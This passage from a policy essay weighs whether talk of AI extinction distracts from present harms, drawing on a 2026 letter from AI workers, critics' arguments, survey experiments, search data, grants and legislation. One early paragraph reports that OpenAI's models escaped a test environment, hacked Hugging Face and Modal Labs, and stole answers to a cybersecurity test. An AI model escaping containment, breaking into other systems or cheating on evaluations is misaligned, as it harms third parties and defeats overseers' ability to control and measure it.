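The letter that employees of AI companies published on 28 July 2026 is a harder test, because Gebru and Torres's paper is about why people build AGI, and these signatories build it. If TESCREAL beliefs motivate any of the warnings, they should show up here.

Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a pause. They worried that AI might take over designing its successors and improve faster than people could understand or control. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement three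 years earlier.

A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the models also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, and Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". An event like that can frighten engineers regardless of their views on space colonisation.

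The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on the day it appeared, together with 70 comments in which signatories explained themselves. There were 1,134 signatories at that point:

| Employer | Signatories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

None of the 70 comments mentions posthumans, digital people or settling space. Roughly twenty concern competition, usually the fear that no company or country can slow down alone. Many others concern loss of control, cyberattacks or biological weapons. One anonymous Google employee wanted "a world were my kids can have a full life". A few comments raise matters closer to the DAIR statement. Mathieu Lariviere of Meta began with "present-day discrimination and privacy violations", and Francesca Surraco of Anthropic listed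 labour markets, democratic institutions and the environment.

Torres would still recognise some of the vocabulary. Walker Smith of Meta wrote that we are "in the foothills of the singularity", borrowing the phrase from Hassabis. Several others expected AI to surpass people soon, a premise that Torres says doomers and accelerationists share. But these people have grounds for that expectation in what they see at work. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote that he had stopped writing code within the past year and now gives Claude high-level instructions. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training there, described the models taking over more of the job every month.

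The comments come from only 6% of the signatories, who knew their employers would read them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the signatories also disagreed with each other. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently need an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban, while Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet.

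Company interest is a more serious rival explanation than ideology. Scott (2026) argued in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that government-backed management of the most advanced AI could make the few companies that build it indispensable to writing the rules. That could happen even if every signatory were sincere. Some signatories saw the danger. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines complained that many slowdown proposals concentrate power, and Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his own endorsement "conflicted" because he opposes regulatory capture.

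Gebru also explains such warnings largely in terms of control and money. In an interview with Duran (2026), *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, she said that the same billionaires write a letter every few years, and gave the 2023 pause letter as an example. She interprets these letters as a coded message that the machine god will bring utopia if "we, the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if somebody else does. She first thought OpenAI and Anthropic had been escalating the rhetoric ahead of their stock market flotations, and then that they were using it as an excuse not to float. Her explanation is difficult to test because it covers both outcomes.

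The marketing explanation also fits billionaires better than their staff. Of the 1,134 people on the July list, 267 withheld their names, which would be odd if their aim was marketing. Swante Scholz of Google signed openly and wrote that he worried his own company was making catastrophic or existential risks "much more likely".

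## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

The distraction argument doesn't depend on why anyone signed, because even a sincere warning can draw attention from other problems. It also predates the letters. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 interview study, recorded the worry that stories about superintelligence "may distract from the pressing issues of the day". One interviewee from the arts and humanities said that Bostrom's and Tegmark's thought experiments were easy to talk about, but that this did not make them the greatest risk.

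Critics returned to the argument on the day CAIS published the extinction statement. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker, a research engineer at DAIR, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Baker said such talk distracted the public and regulators from "the concrete harms of AI today". In a tweet quoted by Goudarzi (2023), Bender wrote that "AI bros" scream "Look a monster!" to distract everyone from practices such as data theft. Torres wrote that if AGI kills everyone, marginalised groups lose along with everybody else, but if resources go into preventing hypothetical dystopias, those groups "ALSO lose, because they’ll continue to be ignored", in the version HOLO edited.

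Bender accused people of distracting the public on purpose, whereas Baker and Torres could be right even if nobody meant to distract anyone. The effects they describe also need different kinds of evidence. Talk of extinction might lower public concern about present harms, take up media attention, divert money, use up lawmakers' time, or help companies avoid accountability, and it could have any one of these effects without the others.

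In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the argument from editorials, blogs and interviews, and found that its proponents had not established cause and effect. Uuk works for FLI, so he has a stake in the answer, but the objection is sound. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was also spreading. The simplest explanation is that ChatGPT caused both. Almost any comparison of 2023 with 2022 has the same problem, because interest in all AI topics was rising.

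### What the signatories answered

Popular Science quoted Hendrycks as saying that it would be reckless to attend only to present harms and also reckless to ignore them. He was talking about what people should do, while Baker's complaint was about what they would do in practice.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) gave a more practical answer about a week after the statement, when it published *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, which endorsed three measures that others had proposed for present harms. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, had proposed legal liability for developers and regulation of AI systems from the choice of training data onwards. The European Union's draft AI Act had proposed that a human should be able to override a high-risk system. CAIS explained in its newsletter that liability would cover everything from copyright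 infringement to creating chemical weapons.

The DAIR statement also called for AI builders to bear responsibility and disclose their training data, so a lawmaker can vote for those measures without deciding which camp is right. But measures that serve only one camp's purpose, such as a law on content moderators' pay to address present harms or a cap on training computation to help prevent extinction, can still compete for a place on the agenda.

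When CNN asked Hinton in May 2023 about Gebru's dismissal from Google, he said her ideas "aren’t as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over, according to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023). Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a former organiser of protests inside Google, took this to mean "Those aren’t existential to me". In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she said that Hinton's alarm distracted people from the handful of corporations that control the technology.

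Rolling Stone India reports that Hinton, when asked again, still thought being replaced as "the apex intelligence" was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. But he added that bias and discrimination were happening now and "need to be confronted urgently". He also listed them first among six concerns about AI at an event covered by Innovation Leader.

Hinton ranked bias second but didn't tell people to ignore it. When money or time is short, though, the second priority may get nothing. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how likely extinction is, the factual dispute that Brennan identified.

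In June 2023 Gebru signed a statement from the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), the main academic meeting on the social harms of AI. More than 250 members of its community eventually signed. The signatories said their research had "long anticipated harmful impacts of AI systems of all levels of complexity and capability". They mentioned biased algorithms that deny people life-saving healthcare, and called on policymakers to use existing tools to design, audit or resist AI systems. They did not mention extinction or accuse anyone of causing a distraction.

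Perhaps for that reason, the list includes people on both sides of the supposed divide, among them Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Baeza-Yates, who had also signed the pause letter. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser who signed, wrote on Twitter that present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" both deserved urgent attention, as VentureBeat reported. Plenty of people could evidently hold both concerns, but it is harder to tell from a list of names whether institutions can fund and legislate for both.

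### Does reading about extinction make people care less?

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Study 3, in June, had 4,800 in the United States.

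Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

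Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. Because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, they adjusted the P-values to account for chance findings. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

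| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
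| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If talk of extinction distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one rating fell. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance. The drop did not reappear in Study 3, where the unadjusted P-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a drop of 0.42 unlikely. However, half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant in that study rated one randomly chosen harm instead of all of them, so a small distraction effect in some settings remains possible.

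In Study 1, the extinction headlines made participants think AI more capable of causing immediate harms too, which is the opposite of distraction. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Hoes as saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. That qualification matters because participants read five headlines and answered straight away, whereas the critics were worried about how years of coverage would affect institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.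 Participants could also rate every risk as very worrying, whereas money a foundation spends on one risk is unavailable for others.

### Which warnings move people to act?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 people in the United States in October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four messages chosen at random and had to pick the most and the least compelling.

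Jobs ranked first of the six themes, children also did well, and existential risk came last. Even among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk ranked only fourth. Each theme had three messages, so the wording of a single message can greatly affect a theme's average, as a line about a chatbot therapist did when it lowered the score for mental health. But Trippenbach and Scala had no obvious reason to want existential risk to come last, since they work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants public pressure for rules that would also reduce the risk of extinction.

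Trippenbach and colleagues asked what would make someone sign a petition or contact a representative. They did not test whether hearing about extinction makes people less willing to act on something else. Their results weaken one version of the distraction argument, that extinction draws attention away from other harms because it is the more gripping story. When people had to choose between extinction and jobs, they found jobs more compelling. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore advise campaigners who fear extinction to talk about jobs and children, and to use the resulting pressure to win safety testing, audits and liability.

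### Media attention and money

Google search data suggest that the letters had little lasting effect on public interest. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite both letters, and that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until stories about chatbots and suicide appeared in August 2025. It is therefore very unlikely that concern about extinction distracted the public from present harms. But the letters do not seem to have produced much interest in regulation either, which is disappointing for signatories who hoped that any alarm would help.

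Interest in present harms mostly grew in 2023. Searches for "AI ethics" were 1.0 standard deviation higher in the months after the spring's extinction coverage than in the months after ChatGPT's release, and searches for "algorithmic bias" were 0.5 higher. Searches for Gebru and Bender barely changed, and those for lethal autonomous weapons fell by 0.5.

An AI governance analyst closer to the camp that fears extinction used search data to try to separate the effect of extinction talk from that of general excitement about AI. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for Bender rose by an estimated 0.4 and those for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, by 0.3. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and those for AI ethics by 0.1. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. The two declines give the critics a little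 support, though people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

These estimates are weak evidence of cause and effect because they assume that general interest in AI was the only thing that influenced both kinds of search, which is unlikely. In May 2023, for example, the White House called in the heads of AI companies to discuss near-term and long-term risks (Fortune, 2023), and such a meeting could lead people to search for both.

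Search data also measure readers' interest rather than press coverage, so a count of news stories about bias or exploited workers before and after the letters would be better evidence. The warnings clearly prompted some coverage of the critics. Whittaker, Narayanan and Bender gained Twitter followers faster around that time. Rolling Stone used Hinton's alarm to introduce a long article about Gebru and other women who had warned of present harms. The article included the case of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her because of a false facial-recognition match.

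Grants from two big American foundations to critics' organisations do not show a decline in funding. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, which raised its support from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. Ford's annual support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from about $110,000 under a 2021 grant to $440,000 under an August 2023 grant. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, but gave no timetable.

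Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of this money may reflect decisions made before the letters. A few grants are also weak evidence about funding for a whole field. The MacArthur Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over two years in 2021, and the same records show no second grant through November 2023. More importantly, Torres's argument concerns what else the money for extinction research could have paid for. Showing a loss would require evidence that donors to FLI or CAIS would otherwise have supported work on bias or labour. It seems doubtful that Buterin and Tallinn would have done so, but more plausible that a government would have spent its research budget that way.

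### Lawmakers' time

The critics' best evidence comes from how governments responded. The Center for AI Safety itself boasted of how quickly official attitudes had changed. The White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI, and a few months later the administration's research plan called for work on existential risk. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, responded to the extinction statement that his government was "looking very carefully at this".

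In November 2023 Sunak's government hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth combined democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. That argument has some merit, since a country can regulate its own police force's use of facial recognition without a summit. Even so, the summit gave ministers' time to existential risk and left bias and misinformation to be dealt with elsewhere.

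Many organisations warned that talk of extinction could draw attention from present harms. In October 2023 Human Rights Watch (2023) joined others in urging Congress to put current impacts at the centre of its work on AI, while welcoming the "intense attention" Congress was already paying. A House of Lords committee warned that exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. These warnings come from people close to the process, but they do not measure how much time lawmakers lost to talk of extinction.

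Present harms stayed on the agenda in Washington. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement, and Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". She had met Biden that summer and told him about Robert Williams, a Black man wrongfully arrested in Detroit. Between June and November, members of Congress from both parties also introduced bills on workers' rights, privacy, deepfakes and elections. The bills are weaker evidence than the executive order, because introducing a bill takes far less effort than passing one.

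### Accountability

The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, has called for legal liability for harm from AI. Fernandez (2023), in *FLI position on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence*, told the European Commission that AI needs "a coherent and strong liability framework". The institute also asked the US Senate to make developers liable, in civil or criminal law, for harm from deepfakes. If extinction talk were meant to shield companies, the institute would be expected to avoid the subject of liability.

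The critics are mainly suspicious of companies. In 2024, a California bill, SB 1047, would have made developers of the largest models answerable for catastrophic harm. Hinton and Bengio supported it. OpenAI opposed it, although Altman had signed the extinction statement. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The episode supports Bender's distrust of executives, but not the idea that scientists who warn of extinction are helping them avoid scrutiny.

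The veto may have hurt people who were never worried about extinction. A later report for Newsom on AI policy avoided the question of liability, and Tech Policy Press argued that legislators could now expect any liability bill to be vetoed too. Californians would then lack strong protection from scams, deepfakes and discrimination. A critic could reasonably say that the fight over catastrophes had ruined the chances of a law on more ordinary harms, though Newsom might have resisted that law anyway.

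The critics also object to whose views are heard. In a joint statement with other civil society groups, the AI Now Institute warned that treating "a narrow section of the AI industry" as the main experts on risk could concentrate power further and produce rules that don't work. Swoboda and colleagues reply that academics, politicians and people from civil society also signed the extinction statement. They did, but the chief executives who signed it have far easier access to ministers than most of the other signatories.

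| Claim about extinction talk | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| It lowers public concern about present harms | One small drop in Study 2, just short of significance | Hoes and Gilardi found no drop in the larger Study 3 |
| It takes media attention | Slightly fewer searches for AI ethics and copyright | More searches for most present harms; no count of news stories |
| It takes money | One DAIR grant with no recorded successor by late 2023 | Larger Ford grants in 2023 and a $200 million pledge |
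| It takes lawmakers' time | Three of four risk roundtables at Bletchley Park | Biden's executive order covered present harms widely |
| It helps companies avoid accountability | OpenAI opposed SB 1047 after Altman signed the warning | FLI and CAIS asked for developer liability |
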